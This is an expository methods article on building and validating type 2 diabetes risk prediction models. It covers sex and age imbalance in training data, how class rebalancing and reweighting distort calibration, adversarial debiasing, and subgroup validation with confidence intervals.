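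An equation with ten weights needs about 80 cases of diabetes, which is a small number by the standards of diabetes cohorts. *Development and evaluation of a risk score for type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a study in rural China, used data from 3,707 women and 1,746 men. If 12.4% of the men had diabetes, there would be about 217 male cases. An imbalance of two to one is therefore no reason to discard women's records or duplicate men's.

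QDiabetes has separate equations for women and men, which its 77,895 cases in women and 100,419 in men can easily support. Coles, Khunti and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of type 2 diabetes risk in people with non-diabetic hyperglycaemia*, also fitted separate models, using data from 109,077 British patients whose blood glucose was already raised. *Development and Validation of Prediction Models for the 5-year Risk* describes a smaller Japanese cohort of 10,986 people aged 46 to 75. The paper's non-invasive model is a single model for both sexes that uses sex, body mass index, family history and diastolic blood pressure, with an AUC of 0.643.

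None of the three compares the designs on the same data. Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence from testing a French sex-specific model, DESIR, and the African Diabetes Risk Score, which uses only age, waist and high blood pressure. Both had AUCs of 0.66 in the Ghanaian cohort and 0.59 in Sweden, while in Soweto DESIR had 0.59 and the African score 0.61. Sex-specific weights from another country did not rank people better, though weights fitted locally might have.

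For most developers, a sensible default is a pooled model with a sex term and a few interactions, chosen in advance, for factors such as body size whose effects plausibly differ between men and women. Separate equations make sense when each sex has hundreds of cases at every age.

### How existing scores perform in men and women

Royce, Cronjé and colleagues (2024), in *HbA1c comparable to fasting glucose in the external validation*, tested four risk scores on 937 Black South Africans, of whom 676 (72%) were women. They adjusted each score's intercept to the cohort's prevalence and then assessed the scores separately in women and men. The table shows the results when fasting glucose defined the cases. The last two columns give the ratio of predicted to observed cases, so 1 is ideal.

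| Score | AUC, men | AUC, women | Predicted/observed, men | Predicted/observed, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Diabetes Risk Score | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Simplified Finnish score | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.16 |
| American Diabetes Association score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.58 | 2.82 |
| Indian Risk Score | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

Royce and colleagues conclude that the scores generally performed better in women. The AUCs hardly support this. Women had the higher AUC for two scores and men for one, and when HbA1c defined the cases, each sex came out ahead on two. None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with at most 30 male cases in the fasting glucose analysis and only 15 for two of the scores. (The paper prints an HbA1c-based AUC of 0.97 for the African score in women, but the interval beside it runs from 0.75 to 0.83, so the figure is probably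 a misprint for 0.79.)

Calibration clearly differs between men and women. The simplified Finnish score predicted about 13 cases among men and about 82 among women, but there were 30 among men and 71 among women. The total was nearly right because the adjustment used the average of a cohort of mostly women. A single intercept fitted to such a cohort will suit women better than men whenever the score misjudges the difference in risk between them.

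Royce and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Hormones, smoking, drinking and diet may affect risk differently in men and women, and men are more insulin resistant and carry more fat around the abdomen and liver. A score built on risk factors that are more common in one sex may misjudge risk in the other. They add that women were over-represented in the data behind the African score. But that score had almost the same AUC in both sexes, so over-representation does not convincingly explain these results.

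Larger European studies give firmer evidence that models rank men less well. Kengne, Beulens and colleagues (2013), in *Non-invasive risk scores for prediction of type 2 diabetes (EPIC-InterAct)*, tested existing models on 27,779 people from eight countries, 12,403 of whom developed diabetes, and found that the models performed worse in men than in women. QDiabetes shows a small gap in the same direction. Without a blood test, its C-statistic, a version of the AUC for outcomes that develop over time, was 0.834 in women and 0.814 in men.

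Part of the gap in AUC between men and women may have nothing to do with the training data. A model separates cases from non-cases more easily when people's risk factors vary more, and body mass index varied more among women than among men in all three cohorts that Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues studied. A model with perfectly correct weights could therefore have a lower AUC in men, and recruiting more men would not change that.

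### A model trained only on women

The Pima dataset is the extreme case because it includes only women. For a model with one weight for each of the dataset's eight predictors and an AUC of 0.80, the sample-size criteria would require only about 350 people, and the dataset has 768. It can therefore support a small model for women of Pima heritage of similar ages, provided the developer deals with the impossible zeros. It is also reasonable to use for practising methods.

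The training data include only women, so they cannot be used to estimate how diabetes risk differs between the sexes or to check whether the weights for glucose and body mass index hold in men. One of the predictors is the number of pregnancies. Entering zero for a man treats him as a woman who has never been pregnant, and the data provide no way to check whether that is a good approximation. Testing the model on a held-out part of the same dataset would not reveal these problems, because that part also includes only women.

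### Experiments that varied the share of women

Most direct experiments on sex balance use medical images. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto et al., 2020) describes the best-known, in which neural networks learned to recognize chest diseases on X-rays from training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. Models did consistently worse on the sex that was missing from training. When one sex made up 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. Models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex.

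A later paper by Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, complicates this result. They used the same two X-ray collections but took only one image per patient, because some patients had more than 100. They trained models on data with 0%, 50% and 100% women. The mix strongly affected performance for some diseases, but it did not explain the gaps between the sexes. For collapsed lung, models did better on men in one collection whatever the training mix, and better on women in the other. Cropping the breasts out of the images did not close the gaps either. Weng and colleagues conclude that unknown features of each dataset matter more than anatomy.

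Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models on CT scans of only men or only women to outline abdominal organs. In one dataset, the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's was about 6% lower for men's kidneys when the training scans were all from women. But in the other dataset, a model trained only on men outlined women's left kidneys significantly better than one trained on women. Čevora and colleagues suspect that the range of organ sizes matters most, since men's kidneys varied more in volume.

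Both experiments found significant effects in some comparisons and little or no effect in others, although Alloula and colleagues cite them as cases where a group's share had little or no effect on its performance. Together, the results suggest that the effect depends on the task and the dataset, and can be the opposite of what one would expect. Training on equal numbers of men and women also does not guarantee equal performance. In *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020) trained a model to detect skin cancer on images from 886 men and 858 women, and its AUC was 0.76 in men and 0.90 in women.

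Image models learn which features of a picture to use, so a training set dominated by one sex can teach them features that suit that sex. A diabetes risk model starts from measures that someone has already chosen, such as age and waist size. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to that situation. It compared two models for detecting Alzheimer's disease, a neural network that read whole brain scans and a logistic regression that used only age and three brain volumes, while varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100%. The logistic regression performed the same throughout and better than the network, whose results depended on the mix.

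This is encouraging for diabetes models, but Petersen and colleagues kept the share of people with the disease at 34.1% in every training set and measured only AUC and accuracy. A diabetes model can still get the average risk wrong. For example, a model fitted to women alone at the QDiabetes rates and used on men with the same average risk factors would predict about 24% too few cases, even if it ranked the men well by risk.

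### Young men and older women

A developer may check the balance of the sexes and the balance of the age groups separately and find nothing wrong with either. Suppose they combine records from a maternity service with records from a heart clinic, and end up with 6,000 people, half of them men and a third in each age group. With the invented cohort's prevalence in both sexes, the cohort could look like this:

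| Age group | Men | Women | Cases in men | Cases in women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 200 | 1,800 | 4 | 36 |
| 40–59 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 and over | 1,800 | 200 | 360 | 40 |

The totals for men and women are equal, but only four young men have diabetes, and the oldest group has nine times as many cases among men as among women. With 1,000 people in each age and sex group, there would be 20 cases among young men and 200 among older women.

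A pooled model can still estimate the risk for young men by combining what it learns about youth, mostly from women, with what it learns about men, mostly at older ages. This works if the gap between the sexes is the same at every age, but in the Korean figures the gap varies because prevalence peaks earlier in men. Suppose the model learns from older people that men have 1.5 times the odds of women. If young women have a 2% risk, it will predict 3% for young men, or six cases among the 200. If the true risk for young men is 2%, there will be about four cases. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so 200 men are too few to tell whether the assumption is wrong.

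National surveys also have few people or cases in some age and sex groups, even with ordinary recruitment. The survey that Gwira and colleagues analysed would include about 306 men aged 20 to 39, about four of them with undiagnosed diabetes, if the proportion of men were the same at every age as in the whole sample. Older women can be scarce too, and the Japanese cohort had only 17 aged 70 and over.

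Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, note that researchers usually balance their data on one characteristic at a time. They used linear programming, a method for finding the best choice under fixed constraints, to select images that met targets for both sex and age. Their results suggest that sex bias and age bias need different remedies. Including men in the training data improved results for men, but younger patients got the best results whatever the age mix.

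Before fitting a diabetes risk model, developers can count the cases in each combination of age group and sex. If there are too few cases among young men, recruiting more men will mostly add older men, and recruiting more young people through a maternity service will add no young men.

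## Whether to rebalance the training data

Recruiting more people is slow and expensive, so a developer who finds only 40 cases among younger adults, or four among young men, may try to change the mix of existing records instead. Standard software can copy, delete or reweight records, or generate artificial ones, in a line or two of code. Most of these methods exist to correct outcome imbalance, and they also change the risks the model predicts, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

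### Copying, deleting, inventing and weighting records

Random oversampling copies randomly chosen cases until there are as many cases as non-cases. In the invented cohort, which has 1,240 cases and 8,760 non-cases, this adds 7,520 records, so each case appears about seven times on average.

Random undersampling keeps 1,240 of the 8,760 non-cases and discards the rest. About 277 of the 1,960 younger adults without diabetes remain.

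The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates artificial cases. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*.

1. For each real case, the computer finds the most similar other cases, usually five, by comparing their predictors.
2. It takes the difference between the case and one of these neighbours and multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1.
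3. It adds the result to the original case's values, which places a new case somewhere on the line between the two.

Suppose one case is a woman of 32 with a body mass index of 36, the neighbouring case is a woman of 38 with an index of 30, and the random number is 0.5. The synthetic case is then halfway between them, aged 35 with an index of 33. If only one of the women has a family history of diabetes, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the synthetic case has a value of 0.5 unless the software rounds it. The cohort has ten times as many cases aged 40 to 59 as younger ones, so the nearest neighbours of a 38-year-old case may well be over 40.

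Weighting leaves the records unchanged but makes some of them count more in fitting the model. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, a study of patients with diabetes, only 11.16% of hospital stays led to a readmission. The study therefore weighted each of those stays by the ratio of stays without a readmission to stays with one, about 8. In logistic regression, a record with a weight of 8 has the same effect as eight copies of it, although the paper presents weighting as a way to keep the original data distribution intact.

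Developers usually apply all four methods by outcome. They can also copy, delete or weight records by age group, or by age group and outcome together, with very different results for the younger adults in the invented cohort.

| What the developer equalizes | Share of cases among younger adults afterwards |
|---|---|
| Cases and non-cases in the whole cohort | 12.6% |
| The number of people in each age group | 2%, as before |
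| Cases and non-cases within each age group | 50% |

### How balancing changes the predicted risk

Among people with the same predictor values, the odds of diabetes are the number of cases divided by the number of non-cases. Oversampling multiplies the number of cases by 7.06 (8,760 non-cases divided by 1,240 cases), and undersampling divides the number of non-cases by 7.06. Either method makes the odds in the training data 7.06 times the true odds, and the model learns these inflated odds.

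| Age group | True risk | True odds | Odds after balancing | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.144 | 12.6% |
| 40–59 | 10% | 0.111 | 0.785 | 44.0% |
| 60 and over | 20% | 0.250 | 1.766 | 63.8% |

The model now predicts about 4,565 cases in a cohort that has 1,240. At a threshold of 10%, a clinic would have tested only the two older groups before, but now it would test all 10,000 people. The AUC is unchanged because the order of the risks is the same.

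A milder ratio produces a smaller error of the same kind. One case for every four non-cases would raise the odds by a factor of 1.77, turning a 2% risk into 3.5% and a 20% risk into 31%.

In logistic regression the multiplier adds ln 7.06, or about 1.955, to everyone's score. The correction is to subtract it again:

corrected score = score − ln(non-cases / cases in the original data)

For a predicted risk of 12.6%, the score is −1.937. Subtracting 1.955 gives −3.892, which is a risk of 2%. The corrected model gives the same risks as ordinary fitting, apart from chance differences. After undersampling, these risks are less precise because the developer has discarded data from 7,520 people.

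### Balancing within each age band

A developer worried about age bias might go further and equalize cases and non-cases within each age group. The multiplier would then be 49 for younger adults (1,960 / 40), 9 for people aged 40 to 59 and 4 for those aged 60 and over. Because half of each group would be cases, a model using only age group would predict 50% for everyone, and its AUC would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

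Any other predictors in the model can still distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people within an age group, but age no longer contributes anything. The average 30-year-old and the average 70-year-old both get a predicted risk of about 50%, although their true odds of diabetes differ by a factor of 12.

Subtracting ln 7.06 does not repair this model, because everyone then gets a predicted risk of 12.4%. The developer would have to subtract 3.89, 2.20 and 1.39 in the three age groups. Calculating those numbers requires the prevalence in each group, which the balancing removed from the training data.

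The younger group's rebalanced records are also poor data for fitting a model. Oversampling makes 49 records of each of the group's 40 cases, and a flexible model can memorize them. Undersampling leaves only 40 cases and 40 non-cases.

Equalizing the number of people in each age group, regardless of outcome, does less damage. Prevalence within each group stays the same, so a model that handles age flexibly still predicts 2%, 10% and 20%. If the formula is rigid, the extra weight shifts error from one age group to another. In the earlier example, counting every younger adult ten times would lead the straight-line model to predict the same risks as recruiting 20,000 younger adults did, with most of the bias shifted to the middle group. The weighted data would still contain only 40 younger cases. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, warns that such methods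 "do not create new independent clinical information", which only more patients can provide.

### Ten clinical datasets

Andersen and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, July 2026) compared models across ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and again after oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, always to a 1:1 ratio, and tested it on data with the original mix. Three of the datasets concern whether a person has diabetes: undiagnosed diabetes in NHANES, self-reported diabetes in the BRFSS telephone survey, and the Pima data.

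Balancing did not improve discrimination. Across all the datasets, the median AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. For undiagnosed diabetes, an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.83 on the original data and 0.82 or 0.83 after balancing. In the BRFSS data, the AUC was 0.83 before balancing and between 0.80 and 0.82 afterwards.

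Calibration became much worse. If the derivation above holds for real data, the calibration intercept after balancing should be close to the negative logarithm of the ratio of non-cases to cases. The table compares that prediction with the intercepts Andersen and colleagues measured.

| Data and model | Share of cases | Predicted intercept | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
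| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Pima, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 | −0.63 | −0.67 |

The match is close for oversampling and undersampling, even in models much more complex than logistic regression. The paper gives an intercept of +0.62 for a second Pima model after undersampling, but the derivation predicts about −0.62, so the minus sign is probably missing.

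For undiagnosed diabetes, the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome) worsened from 0.027 to 0.184 after undersampling. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored about 0.038.

One exception was a dataset of 3.7 million glucose readings from intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91 but also increased its Brier score about sevenfold. Andersen and colleagues tested only 1:1 balancing, so their results don't show whether milder ratios would improve the ranking.

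### Earlier simulations and a partial dissent

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues had found the same pattern for logistic regression. They simulated 24 situations 2,000 times each, varying the numbers of people, predictors and cases. Balancing never raised the median AUC. Where 1% of people had the outcome, the median intercept after balancing was −4.5 or lower, and the derivation predicts −4.6.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to six algorithms and 18 situations. On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than the same algorithm trained on the original data. One situation, with 1,797 people and a 2% outcome rate (about 36 cases), closely resembles the younger adults in the invented cohort. In that situation, models trained on the original data were unstable, predicting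 risks that were too high in some simulated datasets and too low in others. Balancing made most models overestimate risk and did not remove the instability. After oversampling or SMOTE, calibration varied extremely between simulated datasets for XGBoost and support vector machines, which use a boundary to separate cases from non-cases.

Carriero and colleagues found some exceptions. When the outcome was rare, balancing slightly improved the AUC of random forests and support vector machines. Random forests trained on oversampled data also stayed well calibrated in many of the simulations. This may be because fully grown trees already separate cases from non-cases almost completely, so extra copies of a case change little. But in data from real intensive-care patients, the oversampled forest overestimated risk, as the other balanced models did.

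Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is more favourable to SMOTE. Over five datasets, including Pima, SMOTE raised the average AUC of random forests and gradient boosting from 0.850 to 0.867, and Liu argues that this usually outweighs a small loss of calibration. When Liu recalibrated the SMOTE models on held-out data, however, the AUC dropped to 0.848, partly because the recalibration used 30% of the training records. The recalibrated models had much better risk estimates than the untreated ones, but Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models, so the improvement cannot be attributed to SMOTE.

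Liu also found that the subtraction formula fails for SMOTE. With gradient boosting, it left the average gap between predicted and observed risks at about 0.09, whereas recalibration on held-out data cut it to 0.026. Oversampling and undersampling change only the proportion of cases, but SMOTE also changes what the cases look like. In the NHANES figures, SMOTE shifted the intercept to −1.81, so subtracting the theoretical 3.18 would leave it at +1.37, and the true odds would be about four times the predicted odds.

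Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derived a correction for the risks predicted by models trained on randomly oversampled or undersampled data (*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*). In simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, corrected models were generally better calibrated than uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

### Moving the threshold instead

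People usually balance training data because a model trained on imbalanced data seems to miss nearly every case. Most software classifies a person as a case if the predicted risk is above 50%. In the invented cohort, a model that uses only age group predicts no risk that high, so its sensitivity is zero. After 1:1 balancing, the oldest group's predicted risk is 63.8%, and the model identifies 800 of the 1,240 cases, a sensitivity of 65%.

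Lowering the original model's threshold to 12.4% gives the same result as balancing the training data. A risk of 12.4% becomes 50% after balancing, so both models flag everyone aged 60 and over and nobody younger. Finding younger cases would require predictors that separate high-risk from low-risk younger adults, and balancing does not add any.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed the same thing with real patients. They trained models on 2,695 women to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, and tested them on another 674. About a fifth of the tumours were malignant. At a 50% threshold, the logistic regression trained on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and correctly cleared 96% of the women with benign tumours. Sensitivity rose to between 69% and 75%, and the share correctly cleared fell to between 74% and 78%, whether they lowered the threshold to 19.2%, the share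 of malignant tumours in the training data, or balanced the data and kept the 50% threshold.

The models differ when a doctor uses the predicted risk itself. At risk thresholds of 30% or more, the balanced ovarian models did more harm than good, as measured by net benefit in decision curve analysis, because they classified too many women with benign tumours as needing surgery.

*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, a case study of several algorithms, defends balancing for tasks that only sort patients into high and low risk. It found that balancing significantly raised sensitivity, and it accepted that the predicted risks were too high. But a clinic that needs only a fixed sorting rule can get one by changing the threshold, without distorting the predicted risks. A diabetes model is also likely to be used with more than one threshold, since the English service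 uses 5.6% and others may choose differently.

A developer who still wants to balance should balance only the training data. If copies of the same case end up in both the training and the test data, the model can score well by memorizing that case. If the test data have an artificial 1:1 mix, the test will not show that the model overestimates risk. According to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI requires developers to justify resampling and recalibration. The same paper reports that undersampling gave strong calibration in a model of *E. coli* infection, which made up 7.9% of cases. Undersampling to 1:1 would multiply the predicted odds by nearly 12, so good calibration suggests that the researchers adjusted the risks afterwards or tested on balanced data.

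### Weighting by age group

Developers who want to treat groups fairly often weight by group and outcome together. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, found that ten studies (29%) changed the data before training, mostly by resampling or reweighting subgroups. The standard formula is

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

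In the invented cohort, a younger person with diabetes gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.124 / 0.004 = 6.2, and a person aged 60 or over with diabetes gets 0.62. After weighting, every age group has a prevalence of 12.4%, so a model that uses only age group predicts that risk for everyone. It predicts about six times the actual number of cases among the younger adults, and 496 cases instead of the actual 800 in the oldest group.

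Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm from weighting in 3,000 simulated datasets. In one setting, a minority making up 20% of the population had a prevalence of 13.5%, compared with 10% in everyone else. Weighting increased the share of the minority's cases that were missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed the harm.

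Younger adults in a diabetes cohort are usually in the opposite position, as a minority with a lower prevalence. In the closest simulation, the minority had a prevalence of 7%. Weighting reduced the share of cases the model missed by 11.2 percentage points in the minority and raised it by 2.0 points in the majority. Because the majority was four times as large, this meant about 16 fewer missed cases in the minority and 16 more in the majority per 10,000 people, so the total stayed about the same.

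Results with real patients are mixed. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* weighted its training data by age group when predicting which patients would leave opioid addiction treatment early. The gap in false alarms between patients aged 18 to 54 and older patients fell from 10.75 to 2.63 percentage points for logistic regression and from 8.69 to 0.43 for random forests, but it rose from 5.29 to 7.54 for gradient boosting and from 4.39 to 7.40 for a neural network. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, used an algorithm to search for the best weights on eleven datasets, and the benefit depended strongly on which fairness measure the algorithm optimized.

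Weighting by group is easiest to defend when the developer knows how the sample differs from the target population. In the earlier example, adding 360 younger patients from a diabetes clinic gave the younger group 400 cases instead of 40. If the clinic's patients are typical of younger people with diabetes, giving each younger case a weight of 0.1 restores the true prevalence of 2%. *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies* tested such corrections on simulated data. For logistic regression, every correction was significantly better than no correction when the model contained only main effects, but not always when it included interactions.

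Another good reason to rebalance is that the label misses more cases in one group. Stafford and colleagues estimate that doctors worldwide have diagnosed only 26.2% of younger people with diabetes. At that rate, a weight of 3.8 for each diagnosed younger case would bring the 10 recorded cases back to about 40. This works only if people with diagnosed diabetes resemble those with undiagnosed diabetes, and the diagnosis rate has to come from a survey with blood tests. The standard formula above can't replace this weight because it moves every group to the cohort's average, regardless of the real rate of missed diagnoses.

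Ionescu and colleagues would also accept reweighting when groups should receive a recommendation equally often. This rarely applies to diabetes screening, because a 65-year-old is much more likely than a 25-year-old to benefit from a blood test.

### Training a model to forget age

Adversarial debiasing changes the training process, not the data. Yata and colleagues tried it on the Pima data with a small neural network. A shared layer turns the eight predictors into eight new numbers. One output uses those numbers to predict diabetes, and another, the adversary, uses them to predict whether the woman is under 30, between 30 and 50, or over 50.

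During training, the adversary learns from its errors to guess better. The network reverses the sign of the error signal before it reaches the shared layer, so the shared layer changes in a way that makes guessing harder. A strength setting controls how much weight this gets relative to predicting diabetes.

If the method worked perfectly, the eight numbers would carry no information about age group, and predicted risks would have the same distribution at every age. For diabetes, that would be a mistake similar to balancing inside each age band. In practice, the adversary still guessed the age group correctly 62% of the time, whereas always guessing "under 30" would have been right for 47% of the women in the test set.

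The test set had 154 women, 54 of them with diabetes. Yata and colleagues compared the network with an ordinary logistic regression.

| Age | Cases | Found by logistic regression | Found by the adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 16 | 10 (63%) | 9 (56%) |
| 30–50 | 29 | 19 (66%) | 19 (66%) |
| Over 50 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 7 (78%) |

The gap between the highest and lowest sensitivity grew from 10 to 22 percentage points, although sensitivity improved in the group where it had been lowest. Three women account for all of these changes, with two more found in the oldest group and one fewer in the youngest.

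Yata and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five other random splits of the data. The average gap was 33 points for logistic regression and 30 for the adversarial model, with a standard deviation of more than 27 points. The adversarial model's gap was smaller than logistic regression's in three splits, larger in one and the same in one. The improvement for women over 50 disappeared, with an average sensitivity of 74% for logistic regression and 73% for the adversarial model. Both models had their lowest sensitivity for women under 30, at 45% and 44%.

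To choose the strength of the debiasing, Yata and colleagues compared the sensitivity at five values on the same test set that they used for the final results, which tends to make those results look too good. The highest sensitivity, 64.8%, came with a strength of zero, meaning no debiasing. At the value they chose, 0.2, it was 63.0%, but their main results give 64.8% for the chosen model. The difference is one patient and could come from separate training runs. Either way, the comparison gives no reason to think that debiasing improved on the same network without it.

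### Balancing demographics without using the outcome

Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, balanced patient groups without considering who had the outcome. They used records from an American hospital to predict deaths in intensive care. The training data covered 17,883 stays, 12% of which ended in death. They balanced 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and type of insurance, but not age.

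The researchers first trained a neural network on all the stays. They then cut every combination down to the size of the smallest one, ignoring who had died, and used this balanced subset to retrain only the last part of the network, leaving the rest unchanged.

With the retrained model, the median false alarm rate fell from about 31% to 23% for patients with Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older people, and from 23% to 18% for those with Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Sensitivity stayed at around 80% or more in the insurance groups. A comparison model that used reweighting had almost no false alarms, but its median sensitivity across ethnic groups was only 15% to 45%.

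These comparisons are hard to interpret because they all use a threshold of 50%. At the sensitivity and false alarm rates above, only about 30% of the patients whom the original model flagged would have died, compared with at least half if the model had been calibrated. The original model therefore overestimated risk considerably, and some of the gain from retraining may come from a smaller overestimate. The reweighted model ranked patients well, so its low sensitivity may also come from the threshold. Al Noman and colleagues did not report calibration, which could have shown whether these explanations are right.

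The method also uses little data in its second step. The smallest combination had nine patients among the 4,400 test stays. If its share of the training data was similar, the second step fitted a new final part with nearly 200,000 weights on a balanced subset of about 1,100 stays, roughly 6% of the total.

The same approach, applied to age in the invented cohort, would keep 2,000 people in each age group. Prevalence would stay at 2%, 10% and 20%, so predicted risks would not shift as they do after balancing outcomes. But the developer would lose 600 of the 1,240 cases, all in people over 40, and the younger group would have the same 40 cases as before. Retraining only the last part of a model on this subset limits the effect of losing those cases, because the rest of the model was trained on the full cohort.

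## Testing the model by age and sex

A model can be accurate overall and still fail in one age or sex group, whatever mix of records it was trained on. To check for this, the developer measures its performance separately in each group, using people whose records were not used to fit it. These people should come from the target population and include the same proportion of diabetes cases as that population.

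### Five checks in order

1. Count the cases in the group. This number largely determines how precise the other checks can be.
2. Compare the observed cases with the predicted cases, which are the sum of everyone's predicted risk.
3. Estimate the calibration slope within the group.
4. Calculate the AUC within the group.
5. Calculate the sensitivity at the threshold the clinic will use, and count the people without diabetes whom the model flags.

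The developer checks calibration before sensitivity because they can't interpret a low sensitivity without knowing whether the predicted risks are accurate. A model that predicts half the true risk, for example, will put many cases below the threshold. Every result also needs a 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

For the second check, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues find the ratio of observed to expected cases easier to understand than the calibration intercept (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024). A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk, and a ratio below 1 means it overestimates risk. Some studies divide expected by observed cases instead, so readers need to check which ratio a study uses.

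The straight-line model fitted to the invented cohort, including its 2,000 younger adults, shows why the ratio should be calculated separately for each age group. The model predicted average risks of 3.3%, 8.7% and 20.7% in the three groups.

| Age group | Observed cases | Predicted cases | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 40 | 66 | 0.61 |
| 40–59 | 400 | 348 | 1.15 |
| 60 and over | 800 | 828 | 0.97 |
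| Everyone | 1,240 | 1,242 | 1.00 |

The errors cancel out in the total, and the AUC does not reveal them because the model still ranks the three age groups in the right order. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example of good ranking with poor calibration. A model for judging whether ovarian tumours are malignant had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make the risks far too low to use.

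Gauen, Petito and colleagues, in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, found a similar problem in one group. They tested the American Heart Association's equations for ten-year cardiovascular risk on 161,202 people aged 30 to 39 in a Californian health system, of whom 0.7% had an event. Discrimination was similar in four racial and ethnic groups, with C-statistics from 0.68 to 0.72. However, the equations predicted about half of the observed risk among Black participants, with a ratio of predicted to observed risk of 0.54, compared with 0.96 to 1.07 in the other three groups.

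A single ratio or slope can miss errors that change direction as risk rises. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend calibration plots, which show observed frequency against predicted risk, and suggest drawing them for subgroups too. They advise against the older Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which gives only a p-value, because it can miss serious errors in small samples and flag trivial ones in large samples. Gauen and colleagues used this test in their definition of fair calibration, but with so many participants the ratio of 0.54 is more informative.

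A developer whose test data have no follow-up can still roughly compare predicted with observed risk. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, calculated average predicted risks for 9,987 NHANES participants without diagnosed diabetes and compared them with national incidence figures. For the 1999–2000 participants, the Framingham score, an American model for predicting new diabetes, gave an eight-year risk of 7% for White people and 6% for Black people, while the national figures were 5% and 8%, respectively.

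However, the incidence rates appear to be age-adjusted while the predicted risks were not, and the Black participants were about five years younger on average. Part of the apparent underestimate may therefore come from age. Comparing predicted and observed risk within each age band would avoid this problem.

### Intervals in small groups

Suppose the developer sets aside a fifth of the invented cohort for testing. The test set has 400 younger adults, 8 of whom have diabetes. If the model flags 6 of the 8, its sensitivity is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 41% to 93%. Flagging one more or one fewer case would change the sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. The oldest group has 160 cases, and flagging 120 of them also gives a sensitivity of 75%, but with a narrower interval, from 68% to 81%.

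The table shows how the intervals for younger adults narrow with more cases. The intervals are for a model assumed to predict the right number of cases, with a slope of 1, an AUC of 0.75 and a sensitivity of 75%.

| Younger adults tested | Cases | Observed/expected | Slope | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 0.5 to 1.9 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.55 to 0.95 | 41% to 93% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.66 to 0.84 | 60% to 86% |
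| 5,000 | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 66% to 82% |

With 8 cases, the test cannot rule out that the model predicts about half or twice the true number of cases. Even 40 cases are too few to distinguish a slope of 1 from the slope of about 0.78 expected after fitting ten weights to so few cases. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites advice to test on at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases, and warns that larger samples can still give imprecise results.

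The method of calculating the interval also matters. Gauen and colleagues used the normal approximation for sensitivity, which puts the same margin on either side of the estimate. For 6 cases detected out of 8, that gives 45% to 105%, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. The sensitivity intervals above use the Wilson method, which stays between 0% and 100%.

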